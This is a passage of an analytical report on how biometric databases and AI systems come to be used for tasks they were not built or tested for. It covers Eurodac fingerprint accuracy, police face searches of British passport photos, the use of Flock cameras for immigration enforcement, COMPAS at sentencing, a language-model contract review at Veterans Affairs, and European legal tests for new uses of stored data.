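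Neither proposal has become law. The European Parliament's *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026) noted on 28 September that the American agreement still needed approval from both the Parliament and the Council, and neither seems to have given it since. Statewatch gives the American deadline as 31 December 2026. Even if both approve the agreement in time, searches under it cannot begin until individual member states have negotiated their own agreements and chosen which databases to open. The Dutch proposal, as far as is publicly known, remains the position of one government.

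## Permitted but not tested: accuracy when the task changes

Legal permission for a new use is not evidence that the software will be accurate in it. An error rate comes from testing a particular group of people, scanned in a particular way, at a chosen threshold, and it holds for uses that resemble that test. If the new use involves younger people, worse images or a longer list of records, the old figure may be badly wrong, and the software needs to be tested again.

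### One error rate, four tasks

Suppose again, for illustration, that a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. The table shows what this would mean for four tasks when the person has no record in the data searched. The last column gives the error rate needed to keep false matches to one per thousand searches.

| Task | Records compared | False matches expected per search | Error rate needed |
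|---|---|---|---|
| A guard compares a traveller with one passport | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A gate compares a traveller with everyone booked on a flight | 300 | 0.0003 | 1 in 300,000 |
| An official searches Eurodac | 7.1 million | 7 | 1.4 in ten billion |
| An officer searches a very large face database | 200 million | 200 | 5 in a trillion |

The Eurodac figure is eu-LISA's count of stored records at the end of 2025. The program would work extremely well for the guard but be useless to the official, because only about one in 1,200 searches for people without a record would return no match.

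That last number assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match with one record doesn't make a false match with another more likely. This is only roughly true in Eurodac, because many people have several records. If a stranger's prints resemble one of a person's records, they will tend to resemble the others. The expected number of false matches would still be seven, but more searches would return none and the rest would return more each.

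How much officials can trust a hit also depends on whom they are searching for. Suppose the program does reach one false match per thousand searches and never misses a true one. In 2024, 36% of the asylum applications that Eurodac processed came from people who had already applied in the previous ten years, according to eu-LISA. At that rate, a thousand searches would give about 360 correct hits and probably no false ones. Now suppose that police use the same software, database and threshold to search for a thousand suspects, ten of whom have a record. They would get ten correct hits and about one false hit, so about one hit in eleven would point to the wrong person.

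### What Eurodac's false hits measure

The real software does far better than one in a million at the job the EU bought it for. If a country's fingerprint expert cannot confirm a hit, the country must report it as false. Countries reported 173 false hits in 2024, according to eu-LISA, against about 820,000 hits in asylum and immigration searches, or roughly one false hit for every 4,700 hits.

The same figures give a rough error rate per comparison. Asylum and immigration authorities made about 1.17 million searches that year, each through some 7.5 million records, or nearly nine trillion comparisons in total. If there were no false hits beyond the 173, the software made one about every 50 billion comparisons. That error rate is several times lower than the one required of Eurodac in the table.

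The count of false hits depends on experts checking carefully and states reporting what they find. It rose from 111 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, while these searches increased by only 14%. Poorer prints could explain the rise, but so could more diligent reporting. The count also leaves out missed matches. If a man's fingertips are so worn that Eurodac fails to find his earlier record, he looks the same as someone who has never applied before, so nobody reports the error.

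The 173 also include any false hits from police searches, since eu-LISA does not split the figure by type of search. But police and Europol made only 1,987 searches in 2024, so the figure is almost entirely about asylum and immigration. It also comes from an older system, whose matching software eu-LISA upgraded that same spring, so the new Eurodac needs its own figures.

Even in the original task, the fingerprint matcher was not the main source of error. States have 72 hours to take an applicant's fingerprints and send them to Eurodac, and Cyprus missed this deadline for 26% of its applicants in 2024. Suppose a man applies for asylum in Cyprus, which takes a week to send his prints. Meanwhile he applies in Germany, which sends them the same day. Eurodac then records the German application as the earlier one, and Germany may become responsible for a claim that belonged to Cyprus. The software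 has matched the man's prints correctly, but Eurodac is wrong about where he first applied, which is what it was built to establish. A laboratory test of the matcher would not reveal this kind of error. eu-LISA counted 1,246 of these wrong hits in 2024, seven times the number of false matches, and Hungary recorded 953 of the wrong hits.

### Marks from crime scenes

Conditions for fingerprinting are good in an asylum office. The applicant is present, an operator can take prints of all ten fingers, and Eurodac rejects images that are too poor to compare. It rejected 27,481 sets in 2025, about 3% of those sent for storage, and officials had to submit them again.

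Police cannot retake a fingermark left on a door handle, and it may show only part of one finger, smeared or overlaid by somebody else's. Yet most police searches of Eurodac use such marks. According to eu-LISA's figures for 2025, marks were used in 844 of the 1,103 searches by national police and Europol, and Europol made 615 of those 844.

A mark search returns a list of candidates instead of a hit or no hit, and the list may look much the same whether or not the person who left the mark is in the database. An examiner has to decide whether any candidate is the right one, and the larger the database, the more closely the best wrong candidate will resemble the mark. The accuracy of the search therefore depends on the examiner's accuracy as well as the software's, and on whether the examiner feels free to reject the whole list.

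Someone could test this fairly easily by taking marks from people whose identity they knew and searching for each mark twice, once with the person's record in the database and once without. They would then count how often the examiners picked the right person, missed him or chose a stranger. eu-LISA's statistics for 2025 give the number of mark searches but no error rate for them. The 173 false hits don't show how accurate mark searches are, because almost all the searches behind them used ten good prints. Police are authorised to search with marks, but nobody has publicly shown how accurate those searches are.

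### Children's fingerprints

Two studies by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, are the best guide to how well the software will work on the six-year-olds whom Eurodac now records.

The European Parliament asked for the first study in 2009, when the EU was introducing fingerprints in passports and visas. The Joint Research Centre's *Fingerprint Recognition for Children* (2013) used prints from Portugal's passport register, which covers children of every age. The researchers received 3,264 pairs of prints from 1,632 children. The two prints in each pair were meant to be from the same finger, taken 2 to 4.5 years apart. The researchers checked the pairs by eye and found 30 children whose left and right index prints had been swapped. They also dropped every pair they could not confirm as coming from one finger, which left 2,611. Dropping them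 was sensible, but the discarded prints were probably among the hardest to match, so the results may overstate the software's accuracy.

They then tried several matching programs on the pairs:

- A free program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had an equal error rate of between 10% and 60%, depending on the group of children, with an average of 35%. The equal error rate is the rate at the threshold where a program wrongly rejects true pairs exactly as often as it wrongly accepts strangers. The oldest children did best, at about 10%.
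- One commercial program, set to accept one stranger in a thousand, missed more than 60% of the true pairs on average.
- A second company supplied both its standard program and an experimental version adapted to children. The adaptation cut the equal error rate from about 40% to about 27%.

A false acceptance rate of one in a thousand is tolerable at a passport gate. In a search of 7.1 million records, the same rate would produce about 7,100 wrong matches. Raising the threshold to remove them would make the software miss even more of the children than the 60% it already misses.

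These numbers do not predict Eurodac's accuracy. The programs compared single index fingers, whereas Eurodac uses all ten fingers. Most of the children were very young, and only about 150 pairs came from children over seven. About half the images had large areas of low contrast, by the researchers' estimate, and one contained no fingerprint. A patient operator with a good scanner would get better results from a six-year-old.

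The JRC concluded that recognising children aged between six and 12 was "achievable with a satisfactory level of accuracy" under appropriate conditions. This was a judgement about what careful work could achieve, and much of that work remained to be done. The researchers had no adult prints taken in the same way, so they could not tell how much of the error came from the children's age and how much from bad scanning. They tested alternative scanners on six adult staff members. They said a real performance test would need prints from tens of thousands of people, and recommended larger trials of taking children's prints. As Statewatch points out, the study made no explicit recommendation on the age limit. The Commission nevertheless proposed a limit of six for Eurodac three years later.

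### A child's prints after seven years

*Automatic fingerprint recognition* (Beslay, Galbally and Haraksim, 2018) used a larger dataset, again from Portugal's passport register, with 437,204 prints from 132,049 people aged up to 25 or over 64. It measured how the score for two prints of the same finger fell as the time between them grew. After seven years, the score had fallen by about 10% for people first fingerprinted between the ages of 13 and 25, and by about 50% for children first fingerprinted between five and 12. Most of the children's loss came as the gap grew from two years to four.

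This seems to conflict with the 2013 study, which found that the time between prints made almost no difference over a similar period. The later study had far more children and probably deserves more weight. But a fall in scores does not necessarily mean a similar rise in errors. Two prints of the same finger can lose half their score and still match if they started far enough above the threshold. Beslay and colleagues cite a 2015 study of 15,597 people in which scores fell over the years while accuracy stayed fairly stable, although its subjects came from police files. The number of children missed after seven years would depend on the software and its threshold.

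The likely cause is growth. In a growing finger, the ridge endings and splits that the software compares move apart. The researchers marked these points by hand on 105 pairs of prints from children first fingerprinted at five. The fingertip turned out to grow outward from its centre at the same rate in all directions, so a single multiplier describes the change. For a child fingerprinted at five and again at age *t*, it is

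*g*(*t*) = −0.0034*t*² + 0.08*t* + 0.67

At age 11 the formula gives a multiplier of about 1.14, so each point lies 14% further from the centre than it did at five. The researchers used the multiplier to correct 908 other pairs of prints before comparing them. The correction raised scores by roughly 60% to 70% for prints taken five or six years apart. This remedy looks promising, but a person had to mark the centre of each print by hand, and the formula covers only children first fingerprinted at five.

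Suppose Greece takes the fingerprints of a six-year-old girl who applies for asylum with her mother in September 2026. If they apply again in Belgium that winter, her fingers will hardly have changed, and the software has a good chance of finding the Greek record. Allocating asylum claims usually involves comparing prints taken a few months apart, as in this case.

Protecting children, a purpose lawmakers added to Eurodac, can require matching fingerprints taken many years apart. If a girl fingerprinted at six goes missing and police in Spain find her at 13, the software has to match prints taken seven years apart, the longest gap the researchers measured. Eurodac keeps applicants' prints for ten years. If the software misses the match, the girl will appear never to have been registered, and the police will have no reason to suspect a mistake. Vavoula raises a similar doubt about how reliable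 children's biometrics are over such a long retention period. Using all ten fingers, correcting for growth and taking new prints every few years would help, but the evidence for accuracy is weakest for child protection, one of the main reasons lawmakers gave for including children.

### Searching by face

Eurodac is due to search by face as well, once eu-LISA has studied how reliable that would be. The best-known public tests of face recognition come from NIST, which runs developers' programs on large sets of government photographs. In 2018 it reported that, with good portrait photographs and 12 million people in the database, the best programs failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with about 4% for the best result in 2014.

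This measures how often a program misses someone who is in the database. A person who is not in it risks a false match, and NIST's findings on false matches were less reassuring. In 2019 it reported on 189 programs and found that false matches in one-to-one checks were often 10 to 100 times more common for some ethnic groups than for others. They were also more common for children and old people than for the middle-aged. Programs have improved since then, and the differences varied widely between programs, so these figures do not describe the software that eu-LISA will choose. But they show that an average over adults cannot replace a test on children, or on the nationalities that Eurodac mostly records.

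NIST's 2018 report also found that for roughly a tenth of the images, those that were old or of poor quality, the right match often scored no higher than a wrong one, and a person had to decide.

### From the border to the street

In the United States, face matching has already moved from the border to a harder setting, the streets. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection, which guards the borders, use a face-matching phone app called Mobile Fortify. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) described the app as border technology that ICE had repurposed.

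In *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, Cox (2026) describes a phone app that officers use to scan the face of somebody they have stopped. The app searches many government databases and returns biographical details, including whether the person is under an order to leave the country.

Using the app to identify someone in the street differs from a border check in almost every respect that affects accuracy. A traveller at an airport desk stands still, faces a fixed camera and holds a passport, so the officer can compare one face with one photograph. In the street, the light may be poor and the person may be turning away. Unless they show a document, the app has to find them among everyone on file. Even perfect accuracy at the airport desk would be very weak evidence of the app's accuracy in the street.

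If a program wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, searching a database of 200 million faces for someone who wasn't in it would return about 200 wrong people (see the table at the start of this section). An app that shows only the best match would hide the other 199. Real programs do much better than one in a million on good photographs, but keeping false matches to one search in a thousand would require an error rate about 200,000 times lower than that.

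Cox reports that officers have used Mobile Fortify on US citizens and that it misidentified one woman twice. These few known cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many scans officers have run or how many mistakes went unnoticed. A citizen can produce a passport later, but a person whom the app confuses with somebody under a removal order may be in detention before anyone looks at other evidence.

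A false match can do much more harm when the officer takes it as proof of identity and stops inquiring, instead of treating it as a lead and checking the name against documents, fingerprints or an address. The app makes this tempting because the screen that names the person can also show the reason for detaining them.

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a bad cheque after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy treated matches only as leads, but the detective failed to verify who he was. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit, holding that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated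 conclusion by AI". The claims against the detective remain unproven. If they are true, the detective used the match for a decision that the department had ruled out, without any change to the software or the database.

ICE plans a second, similar app that would let potentially more than a thousand local police agencies check a person's immigration status against hundreds of millions of images, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, told Cox that the system was known to generate false matches and would keep the data for 15 years, and that local police had no training in immigration decisions. Anderson reported on 19 June 2026, in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, that some local forces already had access to an ICE face recognition app.

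## How deployed AI systems come to be used for other tasks

Eurodac took on new tasks because the Commission proposed them and EU lawmakers voted for them. Most AI systems have no founding law, so their users can change the task without asking a parliament. Kornweitz gives the example of a system that controls which workers may enter a company's grounds. The employer might later use it to record attendance or check for face masks, a change a manager could probably make in an afternoon.

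Four cases from Britain and the United States show how deployed AI systems come to be used for other tasks. In Britain, a new search tool gave old photographs a new use. American police departments shared a camera network, and officers used it for another agency's work. A Wisconsin judge used a score to make a more serious decision than its makers intended it for. An engineer gave a general-purpose language model a job that nobody seems to have tested it on.

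### Passport photographs and a new search tool

Anyone who applies for a British passport has to send a photograph. Detectives once had no practical way to search these photographs for an unknown suspect, because nobody can compare one face with tens of millions by eye. Face recognition made such searches practical, and police forces have used it on the passport photographs since at least 2019. Wilding and Hymas revealed the practice early in 2024, after a freedom of information request, in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database*. They counted 391 searches in five years, most of them in 2023, when more than two thirds of the territorial forces in England, Wales and Scotland made at least one.

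Privacy International's *Revealed* gives fuller figures, which the campaign group Big Brother Watch later obtained. Between them, 31 forces made two passport searches in 2020, 417 in 2023 and 377 in the first ten months of 2024. Police also searched the immigration database, which holds roughly 92 million photographs from visa and other files, 16 times in 2023 and 102 times in 2024.

Parliament never decided to let police search passport photographs. Officers sent requests to the Passport Office, which approved them case by case. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, bases the searches on the common law and on the royal prerogative, powers that ministers exercise without an act of Parliament. It told Wilding and Hymas that police used the searches only for the most serious offences, but outsiders could not check this because no rules had been published. In October 2023 the policing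 minister, Chris Philp, announced that he would tell officers to use passport photographs in all burglary, theft and shoplifting cases. The Home Office has since denied that such searches take place.

Big Brother Watch and Privacy International then threatened to sue, and the Home Office replied that it was working on a policy. It first published one on 15 September 2025, according to the update history of its *Facial image search requests* (2025). That was at least six years after the searches began.

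The current version of the Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* (2026) normally requires a police officer of about inspector rank to approve each request. The force must confirm that it has tried every other reasonable way to identify the person. The search must serve national security, prevent a serious risk to life or concern a serious crime. A serious crime is any sexual offence, or an act that could normally bring at least two years in prison and involves violence, grooming, online crime or large financial gain. At least two trained Home Office staff must confirm a match before the police see it. These conditions resemble those of the 2013 Eurodac law, but ministers can rewrite them without asking Parliament.

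The rules are looser inside the ministry. Guidance that the Home Office (2026) issued in August lets its own immigration and border officers request a search to find out whether a person "has acted unlawfully", with no threshold of seriousness. Some teams can search the immigration photographs directly. The guidance is also inconsistent, since one passage limits searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life, while another, two pages later, allows many more purposes.

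Nobody seems to have published an error rate for searches that compare street-camera images with passport photographs. The Home Office released bias reports on face-matching algorithms with its plans for new laws, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. The reports are useful, but accuracy also depends on the image and on the staff who choose among the candidate matches, as it does with crime-scene marks in Eurodac. The guidance warns police not to treat a match as an expert opinion, or a negative result as proof that the person is absent from the database.

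The law may now catch up with police access to images on government databases. The Home Office's consultation paper *Options assessment* asked when such access might be justified. On 4 November 2026 the ministry announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The British figures are also relevant to why police searched Eurodac so rarely. In 2023, national police forces made 1,592 searches of Eurodac under strict legal conditions, and British forces made 417 passport searches under no published conditions. Both numbers are very small compared with the number of serious crimes. Something other than the law must have kept the British number down, perhaps the need to send each request to a small specialist team, whose help still depends on its capacity.

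### Cameras that look for someone else

Flock Safety, an American company, sells police departments cameras that read the number plates of passing cars and record their make and colour. It markets them mainly to small towns, for finding missing people and solving crimes such as carjackings. More than 5,000 communities have them. Departments can give one another access to their cameras, so an officer in one state can search for a car in many others.

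In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police were searching Flock's camera network for ICE, which had no formal contract with the company. The evidence came from a public records request to the police in Danville, Illinois, a state that bans the use of plate data for immigration enforcement. The magazine Reason reported that state and local officers across the country ran more than 4,000 searches for immigration reasons between 1 June 2024 and 5 May 2025.

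ICE and other federal agencies got at the data in various ways:

- Police in Loveland, Colorado, admitted sharing their search portal with a federal agent who was working for ICE, according to the ACLU of Colorado, a civil rights group. The logs show more than two dozen searches.
- California police broke state law by sharing data with agencies elsewhere, which then searched it for ICE, according to 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*.
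- Customs and Border Protection regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One police department did not know that it was sharing data with the agency. Flock responded by pausing all its federal pilot projects.
- Florida's wildlife officers, whose usual work is conservation and boating, ran 38 immigration searches in January 2026, according to Ban the Cams' *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* (2026). Flock had already introduced new safeguards by then.

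The Florida searches may well have been lawful for the officers, because the state has been expanding a federal programme that gives its police immigration powers. But the searches reached thousands of networks across the country, and the towns running them had not necessarily agreed to help with immigration enforcement.

A police department can also take part in immigration enforcement without any officer typing a search. When a car passes a Flock camera, the system compares its plate with lists of wanted vehicles. Many departments use lists from the FBI, in categories such as stolen vehicles and missing persons. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that one widely used list targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. When that list is switched on, a town's cameras check every passing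 car against it.

Responsibility for this network's use in immigration enforcement is hard to assign to one person, because Flock built the sharing function, each department chose its settings, and individual officers ran the searches. No legislature or city council had to approve the combined result.

The software reads plates as it did before, so tests of its accuracy remain valid, but officers now infer something different from a correct reading. Police looking for a stolen car only need to find the car. Immigration officers are looking for a person, and a plate identifies only the car, which may be driven by someone else, such as the owner's sister. Apparently nobody has measured how often such stops pick out the wrong person.

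### A risk score in the courtroom

The best-known case of a score that came to be used in a more serious decision is that of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin in 2013 to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. Before sentencing, corrections staff prepared a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. It rated him high on every measure of reoffending.

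COMPAS ranks a person against a sample of other offenders. Its developer intended it to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole. The report on Loomis included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless listed the risk assessment among his reasons for refusing probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

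Loomis appealed, partly because the developer kept its method secret and he could not challenge the score. In July 2016, in State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because it found that the judge had enough other reasons for it. The court let judges keep consulting COMPAS, but barred them from using it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also ordered that future reports carry written warnings, including that the developer had not designed COMPAS for sentencing and that nobody had yet completed a study of its accuracy on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

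The change began with the staff who attached the scores and the judge who relied on them. The state's highest court later approved it, within limits. Others had tested the program, including New York, which had studied how well it predicted reoffending among people on probation there. But even a good prediction can be a poor guide to a new decision, as a little algebra shows.

Let *p* be the chance that a person will reoffend, *B* the harm avoided by stepping in when he would have reoffended, and *C* the harm done by stepping in when he would not have. Judged on risk alone, stepping in is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

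*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose that giving extra meetings with a probation officer to someone who would not reoffend does a quarter as much harm as the meetings prevent when given to someone who would. The meetings are then worthwhile if the risk of reoffending is above 20%. If imprisoning someone who would not reoffend does twice as much harm as imprisoning someone who would prevents, the risk must be above 67%. A man with a 40% risk should get the meetings but not the prison term, though the prediction is equally accurate in both cases. COMPAS made this harder to see, because a rank of nine out of ten shows that someone is high in a sample but not how likely he is to reoffend.

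Judges have always estimated risk, mostly from untested impressions, which is a good argument against banning scores from courtrooms. It is a weaker argument for using a score before anybody has checked it on the state's own offenders, since people are likely to trust a number more than an impression.

### A language model and 2,000 contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. That spring Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, began working at the Department of Veterans Affairs for DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, and wrote a program to find contracts the department could cancel. The program used a general-purpose OpenAI language model to judge, from the text of each contract, whether the contract was "munchable", roughly meaning too far removed from patient care to keep.

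ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and its results and described them in June 2025. The model had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It was given only the first 10,000 characters of each one, and it often got the value wrong, listing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. The reporters found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but they could not establish whether the model's label was the reason. Lavingia said that staff checked the lists, and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output.

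The president's order authorised the review in general terms. Nobody appears to have approved this method or compared the model's labels with an expert's before the lists went out. A few contract officers could have labelled two hundred contracts by hand for comparison in a day or two, and the repeated $34 million figure would have revealed the problem even sooner.

The contract program put a model to a new use without validation. Strictly, this was not purpose drift, because the program did what its author wrote it to do and the model had no stated task to depart from. When police wanted to search Eurodac, the EDPS could object that the plan departed from the database's original purpose. Nobody could raise that objection to the contract program, so only a test could have given warning.

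### What the incident records can count

Four cases cannot show how common such changes are, and nobody has counted them directly, though one recent study comes fairly close. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,001 incidents from three public databases that record harm involving AI, covering January 2016 to September 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each record with its linked news articles and assigned labels, with a supporting quotation for each. A second model repeated a tenth of the coding, and a human coder checked 100 incidents.

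The study mainly examined whether companies had warned investors about the kind of harm that later occurred, so it concentrated on 1,901 incidents whose companies had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the event. Under its instructions, coders also classify whether the harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse. The coder first states in one clause what the provider says the system is for. Harm from the system's errors, bias or design still counts as "within purpose" if people were using the system for that job. "Misuse" means a use that does not fit that purpose, and the coder notes whether the organisation running the system, an individual user or an outsider was responsible. Records that do not show how anyone used the system are labelled "unclear".

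The paper gives no totals for these labels, but the researchers have released their data, so others can count them. The nearest published figure is for a different label, the type of risk. "Malicious actors and misuse" accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901. Part of the gap arises because scammers who are never identified do not file reports with the regulator, and the records name no responsible organisation for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents among the 9,001.

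That 43% does not measure purpose drift, because the category covers people who deliberately use AI to harm others, for example with faked videos or automated fraud. MIT's *Incident overview*, which also relies on a language model to classify incidents, tags about half of them as intentionally caused and lists deepfake video generation as the most common primary purpose of the systems involved. The British detective and the Florida wildlife officer, by contrast, thought they were doing their jobs.

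The purpose label fits the subject better, but it would probably also miss some of the cases above. A company that sells face-matching software intends its customers to search large collections of faces, so a police search of passport photographs falls within the provider's purpose, and the provider never promised passport applicants anything. The contract review would also count as intended use, since analysing text is an ordinary use of a language model. Using COMPAS to sentence Loomis would count as misuse by the organisation running the system, because the developer had not designed it for sentencing. The Flock searches could be coded either way, depending on whether the coder takes the provider's purpose to be finding carjackers or finding cars.

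There are other reasons for caution. Allmendinger and colleagues report how well the two models agreed on five other labels, but not on this one. They acknowledge that incident databases depend on news coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Their sample of 1,901 leaves out private firms, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. It includes public bodies only when a listed company also supplied or ran the system. Incidents enter the databases only after someone reports a harm, and a passport search that finds nobody produces no news.

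### Laws, settings and habits

The table compares the four cases with police access to Eurodac.

| Case | Who made the change | Approval | Test for the new task | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches in Eurodac | EU lawmakers | Regulation of 2013 | None published for crime-scene marks | The Commission raised the idea in 2005, ten years before the first search |
| British passport photographs | Police officers and Passport Office staff | Case by case; published policy since September 2025 | No error rate published | Freedom of information request, at least four years after the first search |
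| Flock cameras | Police departments, individual officers and Flock | None for the network as a whole; illegal in some states | None known | Public records requests, about a year after the earliest searches in the Danville records |
| COMPAS at sentencing | Corrections staff and a judge | State supreme court, afterwards | Not yet on Wisconsin's offenders | The defendant's appeal |
| Veterans Affairs contracts | One engineer | A general order to review contracts | None known | Journalists obtained the code within months |

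The public argument came before the new use only in the case of Eurodac. In the other cases, a department switched on a list of wanted vehicles, a federal agency joined a company's pilot project, or officers got used to emailing the Passport Office. Such steps need little or no public justification, and the people taking them may not see them as a change of purpose.

Using a system for other tasks can leave poor records. eu-LISA can report that Hungarian police searched Eurodac six times in 2025, but Greater Manchester Police, one of England's largest forces, could not find out how many passport searches it had requested in 2024. In June 2025 it said that it had no policy or data protection assessment for these searches, and that counting them would mean asking every officer to check their own records (Greater Manchester Police's *Facial matching checks at His Majesty's Passport Office* (2025)).

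However, a government database can also drift to new uses with as little public notice as an AI app if no statute limits who may search it and requires published figures. Police began searching Britain's passport collection without any new law, and Danish police did much the same with burglary samples in their DNA database. Eurodac has a public record because its statute limits searches and obliges eu-LISA to publish figures.

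Some AI systems leave better evidence than Eurodac does. The Flock logs included the stated reason for individual searches, so researchers could identify those related to immigration. Eurodac's logs also record the type of crime for each search, but the public sees only yearly totals. Loomis's appeal led to a published judgment that set out what COMPAS was for and what nobody had tested. Anyone who reads the contract program can see exactly what its author asked the model to do, whereas a human official who skimmed 2,000 contracts would have left much less to examine.

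Eurodac's purposes grew from one to ten through open legislation, so legislating in public does not by itself keep a system narrow. Flock's hidden uses met resistance sooner. The company paused its federal pilots within months of the first report, though Florida's wildlife officers were still running searches for ICE the following January.

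## Legal tests for a new use and the courts that applied them

In Europe, the legal test for putting stored data to a new use depends on who is making the change. An organisation acting on its own must show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. A legislature can authorise an incompatible use, but its law must meet the conditions in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. German legislatures must also show that the police could lawfully collect the same data again for the new purpose.

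The burglary inquiry shows how these tests differ. A detective wants to compare a print from a burgled house's window frame with fingerprints a woman gave six years earlier, when she applied for asylum in Italy.

### Compatibility under the GDPR

Eurodac's rules would stop this detective, because ordinary burglary is not among the crimes for which police may search it. Suppose she asks the Italian asylum office to search its own files instead. The office holds the prints under the GDPR, and Article 6(4) lists five things it has to consider before using them for another purpose:

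- **Any link between the two purposes.** Deciding which country handles an asylum claim has nothing to do with solving a burglary.
- **The context of collection, including the relationship between the office and the person.** The woman had to give her prints, and the officer mentioned only the asylum purpose.
- **The nature of the data.** The GDPR puts fingerprints used to identify people in a special category with extra protection.
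- **The consequences for the person.** A match could lead to an arrest, and a false match would throw suspicion on an innocent applicant.
- **Safeguards.** The office could have an expert check any match, and tell the detective nothing unless the expert confirmed it.

Of the GDPR's five points, only the safeguards support the detective's request, so the office should refuse. However, the GDPR sets no weights for the points, and the organisation that holds the data decides how much each one counts. An asylum office has little to gain from a burglary inquiry, but a company that wants to train a model on its customers' old messages applies the same five points and has a great deal to gain from finding the purposes compatible.

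Article 6(4) also lets the office skip the assessment if the woman consents, which a burglar is unlikely to do. The office can also skip it if an EU or national law permits the new use and is a necessary and proportionate means to an aim such as investigating crime. If Italy's parliament passed such a law ordering asylum offices to search their files whenever the police asked, officials would not have to consider how burglary relates to asylum. EU lawmakers did something similar for serious crime when they opened Eurodac to the police in 2013.

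### Necessity and proportionality under the Charter

An Italian law of that kind would have to satisfy Article 52 of the Charter, and some of its conditions are easy to meet. The law must state clearly when police may search. It must also leave the essence of the right to data protection intact, which a search that returns one name or nothing probably does. Finally, it must serve an aim of general interest. Solving burglaries is such an aim, and asylum seekers' prints would sometimes help solve them.

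Necessity is harder to show. In data protection cases the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, asks whether a measure goes further than is strictly necessary. The detective's own police database might already have a record of the burglar, and the Prüm law lets her search other countries' police databases. A law that let her search the asylum files first would probably fail this test, but one that made her try the police databases first might pass.

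The benefit must also justify the intrusion, which can be measured in different ways. The detective would count only the comparison with the woman's prints, which takes a fraction of a second and very probably shows nothing. A critic would count everyone on file, because each search checks all of them and police could run one for every burglary in the country. The Court assessed the whole system when it ruled on airline passengers' data in 2022. Under that approach, burglary is probably too minor to justify opening asylum files to the police, though murder might be serious enough. Judges can reasonably disagree, because intrusion and security can't be measured on a common scale, and the evidence of benefit is often as weak as the Commission's was in 2012.

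### Could the police collect the data afresh?

In a 2016 judgment on the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asked lawmakers to imagine that the police did not yet have the data and had to collect them for the new purpose. The court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) calls this "hypothetical recollection". A legislature may allow a change of purpose if, in the individual case, the data give police a specific basis for investigating a comparably serious crime or averting a comparably serious danger. For example, if police tapped a phone to prevent a bombing, they could use what they heard to solve a murder but not to pursue a shoplifter.

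The test applies only when the purpose changes. The authority that collected the data may use it for leads beyond the original investigation if it is performing the same task and protecting the same legal interests. Stricter rules cover data from bugged homes and hacked computers.

The detective's search in the burglary case fails the test because she has no suspect. With only the print from the window frame, the police would have to fingerprint every asylum applicant to get the same result, and no court would allow that for a burglary. The search would pass if other evidence already pointed to the woman, because the police could then take her fingerprints today, and comparing the ones on file would give them little they could not get anyway.

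The question is useful because it compares a database search with the mass fingerprinting that the search replaces. But it fits asylum data imperfectly. The German court developed it for information that police had gathered by surveillance, where judges can compare the seriousness of the old and new cases. The Italian officer who took the woman's prints was not investigating anything, so there is no earlier case to compare.

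### Automated analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

Even a use that passes this test may be unlawful because of what software can infer from the data. On 16 February 2023 the German court ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases on one platform and analyse them together to prevent serious crimes. Police in Hesse used their platform, hessenDATA, thousands of times a year, while Hamburg's police had not yet used the power.

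The court accepted that such analysis could find signs of serious crime that police would otherwise miss. But it held that the analysis interferes with people's rights separately from the original collection, because combining records can produce something close to a full profile of a person. Neither law limited the data or the methods. Police could include data on people with no connection to any crime, use self-learning software, look for statistical anomalies and predict how dangerous a person was. The court ruled that powers this broad require at least an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty, and both laws let police act without one.

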